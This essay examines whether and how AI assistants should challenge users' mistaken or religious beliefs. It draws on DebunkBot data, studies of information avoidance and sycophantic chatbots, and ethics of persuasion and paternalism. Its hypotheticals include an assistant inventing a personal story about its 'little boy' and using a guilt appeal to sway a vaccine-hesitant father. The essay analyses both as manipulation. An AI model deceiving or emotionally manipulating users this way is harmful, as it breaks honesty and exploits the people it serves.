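The public version of DebunkBot is unusual because it asks visitors for their beliefs before and after the conversation. Its creators opened the website in September 2024 to coincide with news coverage of their experiments on conspiracy beliefs, and more than 30,000 people had visited it by January 2025. Dollman (2025) analyzed the data in an exploratory blog post, *Debunkbot Analysis*, with permission from Thomas Costello, who led the original study.

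Visitors followed much the same steps as the participants who had the debunking dialogue in those experiments. The most popular topics were the 11 September 2001 attacks, the assassination of John F. Kennedy, COVID-19 and the moon landings.

After the conversation, 61 per cent of people were less certain of their theory, 23 per cent hadn't changed their rating and 17 per cent were more certain. The unchanged group includes the 6 per cent of the sample who started and finished at zero, and so couldn't have become less certain. Without them, about 65 per cent became less certain. Another 9 per cent of the sample started and finished at 100, which was the most common pair of ratings.

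Without a control group, nobody can say how many of the 61 per cent would have become less certain anyway, so these figures support the original experiments less than they appear to. The 17 per cent don't show that the chatbot backfired either, because ratings drift up as well as down and some visitors were probably joking, perhaps including those who claimed that birds aren't real. Dollman also thinks the site's invitation to "test your beliefs against an AI" makes the conversation feel like a contest that people lose by changing their minds.

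The users' demographics are the more useful finding. Nobody paid these people to take part, so they are a better indication than the experiments' participants of who would choose to talk to a debunking chatbot. Their average age was 48, and among those who gave their politics, 68 per cent leaned Democratic and 11.5 per cent Republican. More of them had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma. Dollman observes that this is the group people least associate with conspiracy theories.

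Most visitors left without finishing, and about a third of those who finished asked the researchers not to use their data. People most suspicious of researchers are probably overrepresented among those who refused. The site also classified 44 per cent of people who wrote more than a few words as not having described a conspiracy theory, and two thirds of these went ahead with the conversation anyway.

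This fits the researchers' doubt that many committed believers would volunteer for such a conversation. It doesn't prove them right, because people mostly heard about the site through press coverage of a scientific study, and the site's name revealed the chatbot's position on their theory. An assistant that someone already uses for recipes and tax forms wouldn't have either problem.

Most of the chatbot's messages were longer than 400 words, while most of the visitors' were shorter than 50, and many of the visitors' last messages just said "thanks" or "bye". Dollman tested the chatbot with the claim that the virus behind COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory, and found it a little evasive and friendly in the way a customer service desk is. It gave its most convincing reply only after he asked for the most damaging piece of evidence against his view.

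He then tried a different version of the chatbot, for people who disagree with experts. He told it he was 55 per cent sure that a very low-carbohydrate (ketogenic) diet has benefits beyond cutting calories. The chatbot argued as though he were certain of something absurd. He suggests that it should aim to bring people's confidence into line with the evidence, which might mean moving someone from 55 to 40 per cent instead of toward zero. An everyday assistant would need the same skill, since many of the doubtful claims people make to it could turn out to be true.

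### Assistants that stay within a doctrine

The pessimist predicted that someone would sell believers a chatbot that doesn't challenge their religion. Several groups already offer similar chatbots. Wingate mentioned three to Deseret News: LDSBot for Latter-day Saints, Magisterium for Catholics and RavChat for Jews. Magisterium draws its answers from a selected library of Catholic teaching and scholarship.

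A chatbot can stay within a doctrine without saying anything false. It can accurately report what Catholics believe about purgatory, and a user who has opened a Catholic chatbot knows whose view they are getting. Catholic teaching doesn't require belief in a young Earth, so Magisterium has no doctrinal reason to dispute geologists' figure for the Earth's age.

A chatbot for a young-Earth church would have a harder time avoiding misleading users. If a user asked how old the Earth is, it could say what the church teaches, decline to discuss geology, or state that the Earth is 6,000 years old. Only the last is plainly a falsehood. But if its only sources on rock dating were critical of it, the chatbot could quote them accurately and still leave users with a false picture of the evidence. An adult who picked the chatbot because its sources were one-sided would at least have chosen that.

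Wingate described a parent whose child asks what happens when we die. The parent wants the assistant to give the faithful Latter-day Saint answer, not a philosophical survey of the possibilities. A Jewish or atheist family might want its own answer. Setting an assistant to respond this way seems reasonable for a question with no agreed test, and parents gave such answers long before there were chatbots. The same setting would be harder to justify if it also covered the age of the Earth or the safety of vaccines, where evidence could show that the child was wrong.

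Wingate thinks assistants that fit the user's identity can honour what matters to people, but he is also glad that AI didn't split into rival political versions, and he hopes it will introduce people to views they wouldn't otherwise meet. He expects most people to stick with the mainstream assistants and few to use the small religious ones. Longbeard, which makes Magisterium, claims to have millions of users, which would be a lot for a religious chatbot but few compared with the hundreds of millions who use OpenAI's models.

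## What people choose when they can avoid being challenged

The small religious chatbots show that someone will sell believers an assistant that stays within their doctrine, but not how many believers would prefer one to an assistant that might contradict them. Economists and psychologists studied similar choices long before chatbots by offering people unwelcome information and seeing who turned it down.

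### Why people sometimes pay not to know

Economists have usually assumed that free information can't hurt, because people can ignore what they don't find useful. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, review many cases that contradict this. They count someone as avoiding information only if the person knows it is available and would turn it down even if it were free, so a young-earth creationist who has never heard of rock dating isn't avoiding it.

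In one experiment, people took an intelligence test or had others rate their looks, then received a hint about the result. Those who got a disappointing hint were less likely to ask for the full result, and some paid not to see it. In another, researchers offered people test results for two types of herpes. Five per cent gave up $10 to avoid the result for the type that seemed less serious, and 16 per cent did so for the type that seemed more serious.

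Hope is one reason people make such choices. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disease, don't take the genetic test. They plan their lives much like people who have tested negative, and very differently from people who have tested positive.

Identity is another reason people avoid being challenged. Golman and colleagues give the example of a devout Catholic who has spent a lot of time, money and effort on the Church. Evidence against her beliefs would also cast doubt on everything she has done because of them. People also avoid information for strategic reasons, when they worry about what it would lead them or others to do. Someone may avoid learning how unhealthy a cake is so that they can enjoy eating it. A teacher at a young-Earth school who would have to resign if she changed her mind also has a practical reason not to discuss geology.

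Some simple arithmetic shows how a person could turn down a conversation even though they expect it to support them. Suppose the teacher is 95 per cent sure that the Earth is young. She thinks an honest conversation has a 90 per cent chance of making her certain and a 10 per cent chance of lowering her confidence to 50 per cent. She expects no change on average, because 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95. But if losing a point of confidence feels twice as bad as gaining one feels good, the conversation is worth this much to her:

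(0.9 × 5) − 2 × (0.1 × 45) = −4.5

She would therefore decline. Golman and colleagues point out that this kind of theory predicts more avoidance than researchers see. People are also curious, and in one experiment participants paid for information that could not affect their decision. The optimist relied on this curiosity when he predicted that most people would talk to an honest chatbot at some point.

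In experiments from 1967, people listened to speeches through static, which they could remove by pressing a button. The more often people prayed, the less static they removed from a speech critical of Christianity. This link was weaker than the one between smoking and ignoring a speech about cancer, but it was statistically significant in three of the four experiments.

Two other findings suggest when people are more willing to listen. After making a decision about a business case, German managers chose further reading in groups. Every group preferred arguments for the majority's view, but the preference was weaker when one or two people dissented than when everyone agreed. A church in which nobody doubts the young Earth is like the unanimous groups. People are also more willing to hear bad news they can act on. In one study, 33 to 47 per cent were willing to have a genetic test for an untreatable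 condition, compared with 80 to 93 per cent for a treatable one. The teacher might therefore be more willing to listen to an assistant if she first learned that many Christians accept an old Earth, since she would then know that she could change her mind and keep her faith.

### How many people would rather not know

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, in *Cassandra’s Regret* (2017), asked representative samples of 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain whether they would want to know the answers to ten questions. These are some of the German results:

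| Question | Would not want to know |
|---|---|
| When your partner will die | 89.5% |
| When you will die | 87.7% |
| Whether your new marriage will end in divorce | 86.5% |
| Whether there is life after death | 56.9% |
| Whether an expensive sapphire you bought is genuine | 48.6% |
| The sex of your unborn child | 40.3% |

The Spanish results were similar overall. Only about 1 per cent of people in either country wanted to know everything.

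The question about life after death is the closest to a religious belief, and most people said they would rather not know. But nobody can supply the answer, so the choice was hypothetical. Some may also have said no because they were already sure of the answer, as a confident Christian or a confident atheist might be.

People who didn't want to know about one death usually didn't want to know about the other, but their answers to the more cheerful questions were only weakly related. So someone who would rather not know about the afterlife might still be willing to hear about vaccines. Such answers have some connection with behaviour. Scientific American describes a study in which people who said they tended to avoid information were also more likely, two weeks later, to avoid websites with useful but possibly painful facts, such as their own risk of burnout.

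### Giving up money to avoid the other side

Political arguments are a more realistic test because people can hear them. In *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure*, Frimer, Skitka and Motyl (2017) asked 202 Americans whether they supported same-sex marriage. Each person could then read eight statements against their own view and enter a draw for $10, or read eight that agreed with them and enter a draw for $7. Sixty-three per cent chose the statements they agreed with and the smaller prize (64 per cent of supporters of same-sex marriage and 61 per cent of opponents). In a repeat of the experiment with 245 people, 62 per cent did so.

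This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the participants gave up only a chance of winning an extra $3. If there was one prize for about 200 people, their choice cost them an average of 1.5 cents. The experiment also had no control group choosing between two sets of neutral statements, so some people may have taken the smaller prize out of carelessness. More than a third chose to read the other side's arguments, which may be enough for the optimist, who needs people to listen only once in a while, as long as the same people aren't always the ones listening.

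In a later study, Frimer and colleagues asked people why they didn't want to hear from the other side. They expected listening to be tiring and frustrating, and to damage their relationship with the person they disagreed with. A chatbot would remove part of the last worry, since arguing with it wouldn't strain a friendship or family relationship. It could also respond patiently to someone who got angry. Researchers have begun to let people choose between chatbots to study whether this makes them more willing to listen.

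### Choosing between assistants

People tend to rate flattering replies more highly, and many still choose a flattering assistant after trying a more critical one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic AI, a neutral one and one that challenged them. They then picked the one they would most like to continue with, and 54.6 per cent picked the sycophantic one. The published statistics imply that the other two got about 25 and 20 per cent, but not which got which, so roughly a fifth or a quarter of people preferred the AI that challenged them.

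Those who chose the sycophantic AI were especially likely to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful. This leaves some room for an honest, emotionally intelligent assistant to compete by understanding people better without agreeing with them more. But people have little chance to tell real understanding from agreement in a short chat.

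Some people have better reasons than others to want an agreeable assistant. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for personal advice, some participants disliked having a "yes man" that never questioned their behaviour. Others valued the affirmation, often because nobody else gave it to them. One participant had found that seeking support as a trans man could be disheartening even within the LGBTQ community. Someone in that position may reasonably want one place where they don't have to defend themselves.

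People also often choose a chatbot that shares their politics. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One took a left-leaning perspective and searched left-leaning news sites, and the other was its right-leaning equivalent. When people could choose, 88.8 per cent of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2 per cent of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

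This choice mattered less than the pessimist might expect. In an earlier experiment, 412 people each used both chatbots to check political headlines. Both chatbots made people trust false headlines less and true ones more, and they were equally good at reducing trust in false headlines. A chatbot that shares someone's politics can still correct them, as long as it gets the facts right. A believer might choose a Christian assistant and learn from it that the Earth is old. But both chatbots also changed people's trust when the chatbots were wrong, so a congenial assistant that is badly informed or dishonest could mislead people. Nor would a congenial assistant correct a customer who picked it because it won't discuss the Earth's age.

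The best evidence on who would volunteer for a debunking dialogue still comes from visitors to the DebunkBot website, who were mostly Democratic and highly educated. But people who choose to use a chatbot for another purpose may welcome some disagreement. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), a study of a chatbot that helps people decide how to vote, participants worried that the chatbot echoed their opinions, and they praised its counterarguments for making them more open-minded.

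None of these studies measured whether people want an assistant to correct them unprompted. The answer probably depends on the subject. Someone who would be grateful to be told they had misread the dose on a medicine bottle might be annoyed to be corrected about the age of the Earth while planning a church picnic. A survey with questions only about "false beliefs" in general would miss this difference, and most people would answer with cases like the medicine bottle in mind.

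### Believers who ask AI for moral advice

Zheng, Law and colleagues found in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* that the more religious Americans are, the more often they ask chatbots for moral advice. This is surprising, because the Vatican has warned against putting technology in the place of God, and an AI "priest" on a Catholic website lost its title within two days of its launch after a public backlash.

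Researchers surveyed 348 people in March 2025 and 347 in September. People reported how often they prayed and attended services, and how often they sought moral advice from a chatbot, on scales from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). The correlation between religious practice and advice-seeking was 0.31 in the first survey and 0.33 in the second. After adjusting for age, education, income, social status and politics, the researchers found that each extra point of religious practice was associated with about 0.3 points more advice-seeking. Someone who scored 5 for religious practice would score about 1.2 points higher for advice-seeking than someone who scored 1.

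The main explanation seems to be that religious people seek more moral advice from everyone, including friends and family. They were also more likely to think chatbots have some moral authority. In the first survey, these two factors and open-mindedness on moral issues together accounted for almost all of the link. Zheng and colleagues conclude that believers use chatbots alongside their usual advisers, not in place of them.

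This makes the first of the five steps in the optimist's forecast more likely than the pessimist's two chatbots suggest. Many believers may never face that choice, because they will already be asking an ordinary assistant whether to forgive a brother or report a colleague. But people who seek moral advice may not welcome a challenge to their faith. A woman who asks how to forgive her brother may want help living by her religion, and would be surprised to get an argument against it. The surveys didn't record which chatbots people used, what they asked about, or whether they followed the advice. They also measured religion and advice-seeking only once, at the same time, so they can't show that religion causes people to seek advice.

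### Whether people would choose reality

These choices raise the more general question of whether people want their beliefs to be true or just want to keep the ones they have. Some evidence comes from surveys about the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Most people say they wouldn't plug in. This may be because they value contact with reality, but it may also be because they don't want to give up the life they know.

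Felipe De Brigard separated these two motives in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along and could stay or leave. Of those told nothing about their real life, 46 per cent chose to stay. So did 87 per cent of those told they would wake up as a prisoner, and 50 per cent of those told they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. If people cared only about reality, hardly anyone would have stayed. De Brigard thinks they prefer the life they are used to, whether or not it is real.

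Dan Weijers tried to remove this attachment in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014). When he gave people a version of Nozick's original story, 84 per cent refused the machine. He asked others what would be best for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had most of his best experiences in the machine. He told them to assume the machine worked perfectly and to ignore the effects on anyone else. Of this group, 55 per cent chose the machine.

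So the usual refusal to plug in is poor evidence of how much people value reality. But these results don't show that people care only about pleasant experiences either. About half of De Brigard's students said they would leave a life they knew for a real one they knew nothing about, which is a lot to give up if they place no value on reality. His groups were small, and people can't easily predict what they would do in such a strange situation, so the exact percentages don't matter much.

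Attachment to a familiar life could affect beliefs in the same way. A believer might turn down a conversation about the Earth's age because the belief is part of their life, and someone who had changed their mind might be just as reluctant to change back. In that case, the fact that few converts want their old beliefs back would not show that they were right to give them up.

De Brigard told his students that their experiences were not real, and they had to decide how much they cared. The comparison with young-Earth believers is limited because they don't think they are choosing a pleasant falsehood. They may value truth as much as any geologist and avoid the geologist's chatbot because they expect it to mislead them.

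### Asking people before they have met the challenge

A believer who says they don't want an assistant that would question their religion is giving fairly good evidence of which assistant they will buy. Their answer is weaker evidence of how they would feel after talking to one that did, because they have to guess what that would be like. Golman and colleagues note that people often misjudge how information will affect their anxiety, and that knowing the worst can be easier to bear than suspecting it. The believer's answer isn't evidence about whether their beliefs are true, including any about the age of the Earth.

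Asking people afterwards doesn't fully solve the problem. Someone who has left their church may say they are glad an assistant questioned their faith, but they are judging the conversation by their new beliefs. People are often pleased with sycophantic chatbots too.

Researchers could ask people whether they would accept a conversation about a belief they hold, then randomly assign both the willing and the unwilling to have that conversation or an unrelated one. Everyone would have to agree to this in advance, so the study would miss the people most determined to avoid such conversations. But it would show whether reluctant people change their minds as much as willing ones, and whether they are glad of the conversation a year later.

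Researchers could also ask people about a general rule before naming any particular belief. Someone might want an assistant to tell them whenever it has strong evidence that they are wrong about something important, but then object when the subject is their religion. Both answers would be sincere, and the assistant would have to decide which to follow.

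## When changing someone's mind respects them

An assistant that decides to question someone's belief can still wrong them by how it does so. On a simple and popular view, only the method matters. Giving people reasons respects them, because they can weigh the reasons and reject them, while deceiving or pressuring them doesn't. Medical ethicists often rely on this view. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* describes their usual classification, in which persuasion works by reason and argument, coercion works by force, and manipulation is everything in between.

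The view owes much to Immanuel Kant, who held that we must respect a person "in the logical use of his reason". As Marshall explains in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, Kant thought we must not dismiss other people's mistakes as absurd, but must assume that their judgement contains some truth and look for it.

By that standard, accurate reasons aren't enough. Ben suspects the health agency of hiding a link between vaccines and autism. An assistant could give him ten good reasons to trust vaccines without ever considering whether he had a point. He does have a point, since an agency that runs a vaccination programme has an interest in defending it. The assistant could admit this and still tell him that he is wrong about the link.

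### When good reasons are an insult

Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that offering someone reasons can be paternalistic. In his main example, Claire has a month to choose between offers from law schools and from doctoral programmes in philosophy. Her father, Peter, expects her to choose badly. He immediately presents her with salary figures, job prospects and other information meant to steer her toward law, and nothing she says could change his mind.

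Everything Peter tells Claire may be true. According to Galley's doctoral dissertation, *The Ethics of Persuasion* (2026), Tsai objects to a combination of three things: Peter distrusts Claire's ability to gather and weigh the evidence, he lets her see this, and he intrudes before she has thought the matter through.

An assistant could treat a student the same way if she mentioned that she had begun to doubt her church's teaching on the age of the Earth and planned to read about it over the summer. If it immediately gave her all the geological evidence, she would have the right answer but lose the chance to reach it herself.

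Galley replies that all three of Tsai's conditions are matters of degree. Nobody tries to persuade someone whose judgement they trust completely, so every attempt involves some distrust. Peter goes wrong because he brings so much material, so early, and won't listen to Claire's reasons for preferring philosophy. If he had mentioned one article she might have missed and had been willing to listen, there would be little to object to.

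This reply is convincing, but the most persuasive chatbots behave rather like Peter. They outdid champion debaters largely by saying more and saying it faster.

*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a comment on Tsai's article, argues instead that objectionable persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will. If so, the assistant could avoid most of the difficulty by asking the student whether she wants help now or would rather read on her own.

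### Beliefs that people have personal reasons to keep

Marshall raises an objection that applies even to persuaders who choose their moment and listen. It concerns beliefs that people keep largely for personal reasons, such as belonging to a community, and that they or their friends also take as a sign of their good judgement. Marshall thinks many political beliefs are like this, along with some religious ones. A teacher at a young-Earth school, whose job and friendships depend on the belief, is a clear case. An assistant that wants to change her mind has three options:

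- **Ignore her personal reasons.** It explains rock dating as if nothing else were at stake for her, which is insensitive.
- **Confront her with them.** It tells her that she believes in a young Earth mainly to keep her job and friends. This is uncivil, because it attacks her standing as a sensible person.
- **Work on them without saying so.** It tells her about a geologist who is happy in his church, having picked the story to calm her fear of losing hers. In Marshall's phrase, this treats her personal reasons as "psychological puppet strings".

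Marshall concludes only that there is a presumption against persuasion in such cases. Some circumstances, such as fully informed consent, can remove the objection. Others only outweigh it, so the persuader may be right to go ahead and still owe the other person an apology. Consent also has limits. Someone who sits behind a sign inviting strangers to change his mind about the moon landings has agreed to an argument, but he may not have agreed to let a skilled opponent dismantle his whole view of the world while ignoring his obvious distress.

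The argument depends on how much people keep beliefs for personal reasons. Marshall cites the numeracy study by Stagnaro and colleagues, but politics had a modest effect in that study. Marshall points out that keeping a belief involves more than responding to evidence in an experiment, since people also choose what to pay attention to and whom to spend time with. That is plausible for the teacher, but less so for someone with a casual theory about chemicals in the sky.

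Marshall also compares persuasion to hiding the car keys of a cousin who is about to drive to a white supremacist convention. You might owe him an apology afterwards, even if he had dared you to stop him. But the cousin can't drive without his keys, whereas the teacher can hear about rock dating and still believe what she did before. Giving people reasons interferes with them much less than hiding their keys, at least if they get no more reasons than they can deal with.

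An assistant could also raise the teacher's situation without accusing her of anything, by asking what would change for her at work if she came to doubt the school's teaching. Marshall similarly suggests engaging with people without trying to change their beliefs at all. The blues musician Daryl Davis got to know a Ku Klux Klan leader, Roger Kelly, because he wanted to understand Kelly's racism, and after years of conversation Kelly left the Klan. One success doesn't show how often this works, and motivational interviewing, which Marshall likens to this approach, had little effect in six turns with a chatbot. The approach also stops being respectful if the assistant is only pretending to be curious.

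### How silence can be condescending

Galley argues that not trying to persuade someone can also be disrespectful. In one example, David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress. She plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she thinks the government has falsified the science. David is eager to give her the arguments from his lecture, but he decides she is too irrational to follow them and says nothing.

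In Galley's view, David treated Rebecca paternalistically by deciding for her what she could understand. David should have assumed that she had made a mistake, perhaps by relying on bad sources, and that she could correct it. He is probably misjudging her as well as insulting her, since even committed conspiracy believers respond to evidence on average.

This doesn't oblige David to argue with everyone he meets. Silence can be insulting or courteous, depending on the reason for it. He could reasonably keep quiet because Rebecca has six tables to serve, because he doesn't know enough, or because he thinks their outlooks are too different for argument to help.

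It is unclear whether an assistant has reasons in the sense that David does, but the company that trains it certainly does. The company can tell the assistant to keep to its task without distrusting the user. But if it told the assistant not to waste evidence on people who sound like conspiracy theorists, it would repeat David's mistake on a very large scale.

Marshall agrees that refusing to engage can coddle people, especially if they started the argument. Marshall adds that "neither of us is going to budge" is a more respectful way to end an argument than "you're not going to budge".

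### Improving someone's beliefs without their consent

Bondy (2024) argues that if honest persuasion is ever paternalistic, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with someone's inquiry to improve their beliefs. Alvin Goldman began the discussion of epistemic paternalism in 1991 with cases of withheld evidence, such as a judge who keeps evidence from a jury that would probably misjudge it. In *Epistemic Paternalism*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) defends a broader policy of interfering with people's inquiry to improve their beliefs, whether or not they consent.

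According to Jackson's *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, a person can interfere by giving someone evidence they didn't want, influencing how they weigh it, or choosing the order in which they see it. Interference ranges from a talkative neighbour's unwanted facts, which are hardly worth objecting to, to brainwashing and threats. Jackson therefore leans toward counting only intentional and significant interference, though she admits this is still imprecise.

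On that definition, and assuming that the assistant is trying to improve the user's beliefs and the user hasn't agreed to it, some common acts would come out like this:

| What the assistant does | Is it epistemic paternalism? |
|---|---|
| Answers a question truthfully | No, the user asked |
| Offers evidence and waits for a reply | No, the user decides |
| Mentions a relevant fact once, unasked | Barely, if at all |
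| Leaves out a study because the user might misread it | Yes |
| Presents only the arguments for the right answer | Yes |
| Keeps steering other conversations back to the subject | Yes |

An assistant is being paternalistic if it leaves out a weak study because Ben might believe it. But no answer can include everything, and leaving the study out because it adds nothing is just being brief.

Goldman thought that withholding evidence could be acceptable when it made people more likely to believe the truth. His examples include health classes, which don't give drug dealers equal time. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that interference is justified if it meets two conditions. The alignment condition requires that moral and other reasons permit the interference, not only reasons to do with belief. The burden-of-proof condition requires good evidence that the people affected will end up with better beliefs.

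An assistant that hid a discredited study from Ben would have trouble meeting either condition. He may have a moral claim to a straight answer. If he came across the study later, he would conclude that the assistant was covering up for the agency, which could leave his beliefs worse than before. Telling him about the study and its flaws avoids that risk. The judge's position is different because the lawyers know what the judge has excluded and can object, while Ben wouldn't know that the assistant had left anything out.

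Many critics say that epistemic paternalism undermines people's right to think for themselves. *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (2017) defends the view that a paternalist wrongs people by replacing their judgement with one the paternalist presumes is better. Another objection concerns why better beliefs matter. If they matter because they improve people's lives, the epistemic paternalist has to accept that it would sometimes be right to make someone's beliefs worse to improve their life. If they matter only for their own sake, they hardly seem important enough to justify interfering.

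Pritchard (2013), in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, argues that we can't judge epistemic paternalism just by counting true beliefs, because some ways of knowing have a special value. A user who had heard only the arguments for vaccination might believe the right thing without understanding it, and be unable to answer a friend's objection.

### Where emotional skill becomes manipulation

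An emotionally intelligent assistant would notice what Ben is afraid of, and could use that knowledge to help him or to exploit him. Philosophers don't agree on where manipulation begins, as *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* points out. One proposed account, quoted in *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation*, is that manipulation is influence that "bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities". The philosopher Robert Noggle thinks that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which can be a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or too much weight given to a reason.

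Suppose Ben is worried about taking his four-year-old son for a measles vaccination, and the assistant writes, "I felt the same before my little boy's jab. He cried for a minute, and then he wanted ice cream." The assistant made this up. On Noggle's account this is plainly manipulation, because Ben now thinks he is talking to a parent who has been through it, and gives the advice too much weight.

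The bypassing account has more trouble explaining this case, because Ben may reason perfectly well from the false premise the lie gives him. A defender of the account could reply that a lie subverts reasoning by corrupting its premises, but that reply seems to rely mostly on the idea that the lie induces a mistake.

The assistant could instead say that it has no children and tell Ben a true story about a father with the same worry. If the story is typical and leaves Ben about as worried as the facts warrant, he has made no mistake, so Noggle would have no reason to call this manipulation. But the assistant may have chosen a story, as deep canvassers do, because people are less critical of stories than of arguments. In that case, the assistant has bypassed some of Ben's reasoning, even though his resulting belief is accurate.

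Marshall considers deep canvassing manipulative on the face of it. The canvassers appear open-minded while working toward a particular result, and they don't mention their training in how stories affect people. Marshall accepts that protecting vulnerable people may still justify it.

A useful test is whether the method would still work if the assistant explained it. It could tell Ben that it chose this father because his worry was similar to Ben's, and that most children react as the father's son did. Marshall is concerned that spelling everything out can be uncivil, but a parent has no reason to be ashamed of worrying about a child's pain. Explaining the method may well make it less persuasive. Marshall cites a study in which stories lost some of their effect once people noticed the intention behind them.

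The test allows an assistant to use emotional skill, such as choosing gentle words for Ben or working out which of his questions matters most to him. The assistant can also cause an unpleasant emotion without manipulating him. If Ben thinks measles is harmless, an accurate description of the disease will probably frighten him, and on Noggle's account that fear corrects a mistake.

### What is different when the persuader is an AI

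Most of these arguments are about two people talking, but an assistant can discuss the same topic with millions of people and say something different to each. Mitchell argues that choosing who sees which arguments can mislead people even if every argument is honest. For example, an assistant could tell anxious parents only about vaccine safety and tell people who dislike government only about individual choice. Each group would hear only true statements but miss the considerations presented to the other.

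It also matters that so many people would listen to the same adviser. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a different adviser, and each adviser has an independent 90 per cent chance of being right. About 100 people will get a wrong answer, and most of the people they know will have the right one. If all 1,000 ask the same assistant, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody is misled and a 10 per cent chance that everybody is. The expected number of mistakes is the same, but if the shared assistant is wrong, nobody nearby has the right answer and can notice the mistake. Moral and religious questions have no agreed test, so a society could lose much of its variety of opinion on them without anyone being able to tell whether it had moved closer to the truth.

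Unequal skill at arguing makes it harder to treat the other person as an equal. Galley thinks persuaders fail to respect people if they give reasons but won't consider any in return. An assistant can concede a point, but if it does so because it has learned to please users, the concession isn't a response to their reasons. Consent is also less informed when people don't realise that the chatbot they've agreed to argue with may be more persuasive than a champion debater.

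Human arguments often end because somebody gets tired. Since an assistant doesn't get tired, the user has to be the one who stops, and the assistant should make that easy. But its patience also makes more respectful methods practical. Marshall notes that an approach like Davis's takes a great deal of time and energy, and Galley doesn't expect people to engage sympathetically with views that threaten them. An assistant could listen to such views for years with little strain on anyone.

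### The letter to the school

Suppose the school offers to vaccinate Ben's son against measles, and Ben asks an assistant to help him write a letter refusing. He mentions that vaccines cause autism. The letter only has to say that he doesn't consent, so the assistant can write it without stating anything false. It could then do one of four things:

1. Say nothing about vaccines.
2. Add: "I don't think vaccines cause autism. Researchers in several countries have looked for a link and haven't found one."
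3. Ask whether he would like to see what researchers have found before he sends the letter.
4. Tell him that a father who loves his son this much would never forgive himself if the boy ended up in hospital with measles.

On the simple view, the assistant may say nothing, because silence neither deceives nor pressures Ben. Silence isn't epistemic paternalism either, since it would do nothing to improve his beliefs. Galley would object only if the assistant kept quiet because it had given up on Ben. Silence also isn't manipulation, unless the assistant lets him think it agrees, for instance by praising his reasoning about autism.

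But silence may be bad for the boy, who bears the risk and has no say in the letter. Paternalism means interfering with someone for their own good, so an assistant that speaks up for the boy's sake isn't being paternalistic toward Ben. It still has to speak to Ben respectfully.

Stating the disagreement once does this fairly well. Two sentences convey little distrust and leave Ben free to think, unlike Peter's evening of salary figures. Marshall might call the remark slightly insensitive if all Ben's friends refuse vaccines, but it is hardly an attempt to overturn his beliefs. On Jackson's scale it is close to the talkative neighbour. The sentence about researchers in several countries matters because it gives Ben something to examine, when otherwise he could only defer to the assistant's word or dismiss it.

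Asking permission respects Ben's will most directly, and it can't be epistemic paternalism because he decides what he sees. His consent is meaningful only if he loses nothing by refusing, so the assistant should give him the finished letter whatever he answers. If he says no, it shouldn't ask again every time he writes to the school. The drawback is that Ben may refuse without knowing that researchers outside the agency he distrusts have studied the question.

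The appeal to guilt does worst. It might count as persuasion on a very loose reading of the simple view, since it contains a reason, that measles can be serious. But it is manipulation on the bypassing account, because it works by making disagreement feel unbearable. It is probably manipulation on Noggle's account too, because it makes Ben feel guilty about something that hasn't happened and leaves out how likely it is. It also uses his wish to be a good father as one of Marshall's puppet strings.

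The assistant could bring up the same fear honestly: "You're worried about his health. Would it help to compare the risks of measles with the risks of the vaccine?" This acknowledges what Ben cares about without claiming that his worry explains his beliefs, and he can say no.

It seems best for the assistant to write the letter, say once that it disagrees and why, and offer to show Ben more. If he refuses, he knows what he is turning down, and he can still send the letter. If he had asked for a letter about a lost football kit and complained about vaccines in passing, saying nothing about them would be more reasonable, because the assistant wouldn't be helping with a decision about his son's health.

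## Whether to leave people alone with beliefs they prefer to the truth

Ben never said whether he wanted to discuss vaccines, but some people make their wishes clear. Ruth, a hypothetical 81-year-old widow, has belonged to a young-Earth church all her life. She tells her assistant, "I know what the geologists think. I'd rather keep my belief, so please leave it alone." She understands what she is turning down, and no child's health depends on her belief.

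Nobody can believe something while regarding it as false, so it's unclear what Ruth is asking for. She may be confident that the Earth is young and not want clever people to unsettle her, or she may suspect that the geologists are right and prefer not to find out. The assistant can't tell which from one remark, and Ruth may not know either.

### Liberty, faith and comfort

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to other people, not merely for the adult's own good. Ruth's belief about rocks harms hardly anyone, so on Mill's principle an assistant shouldn't make her read some geology before it helps her.

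But Mill thought we may reason with people, and even plead with them, where we may not force them. He also thought that a belief nobody disputes becomes a "dead dogma", which people repeat without understanding it. So his principle doesn't rule out arguing with Ruth. She still has a claim to be left in peace, because the assistant works for her, she has asked, and people may tell even a good friend to drop a subject.

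In *The Will to Believe* (1896), the psychologist and philosopher William James defended a right to believe without sufficient evidence, but only when evidence cannot settle the question and the choice is live, forced and momentous. A choice is live if the person finds both answers believable, forced if putting it off amounts to choosing, and momentous if a lot is at stake. James thought belief in God could meet all these conditions. Someone who waits for proof avoids the risk of error but, if the belief is true, misses whatever good would have come from believing it.

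James's argument doesn't cover Ruth's belief in a young Earth, because evidence has settled that question. It might cover her belief that she will see her husband again. Some atheists would say that evidence has settled that too, but informed people disagree about whether it has, so an assistant shouldn't treat her faith as the same kind of mistake as her belief in a young Earth.

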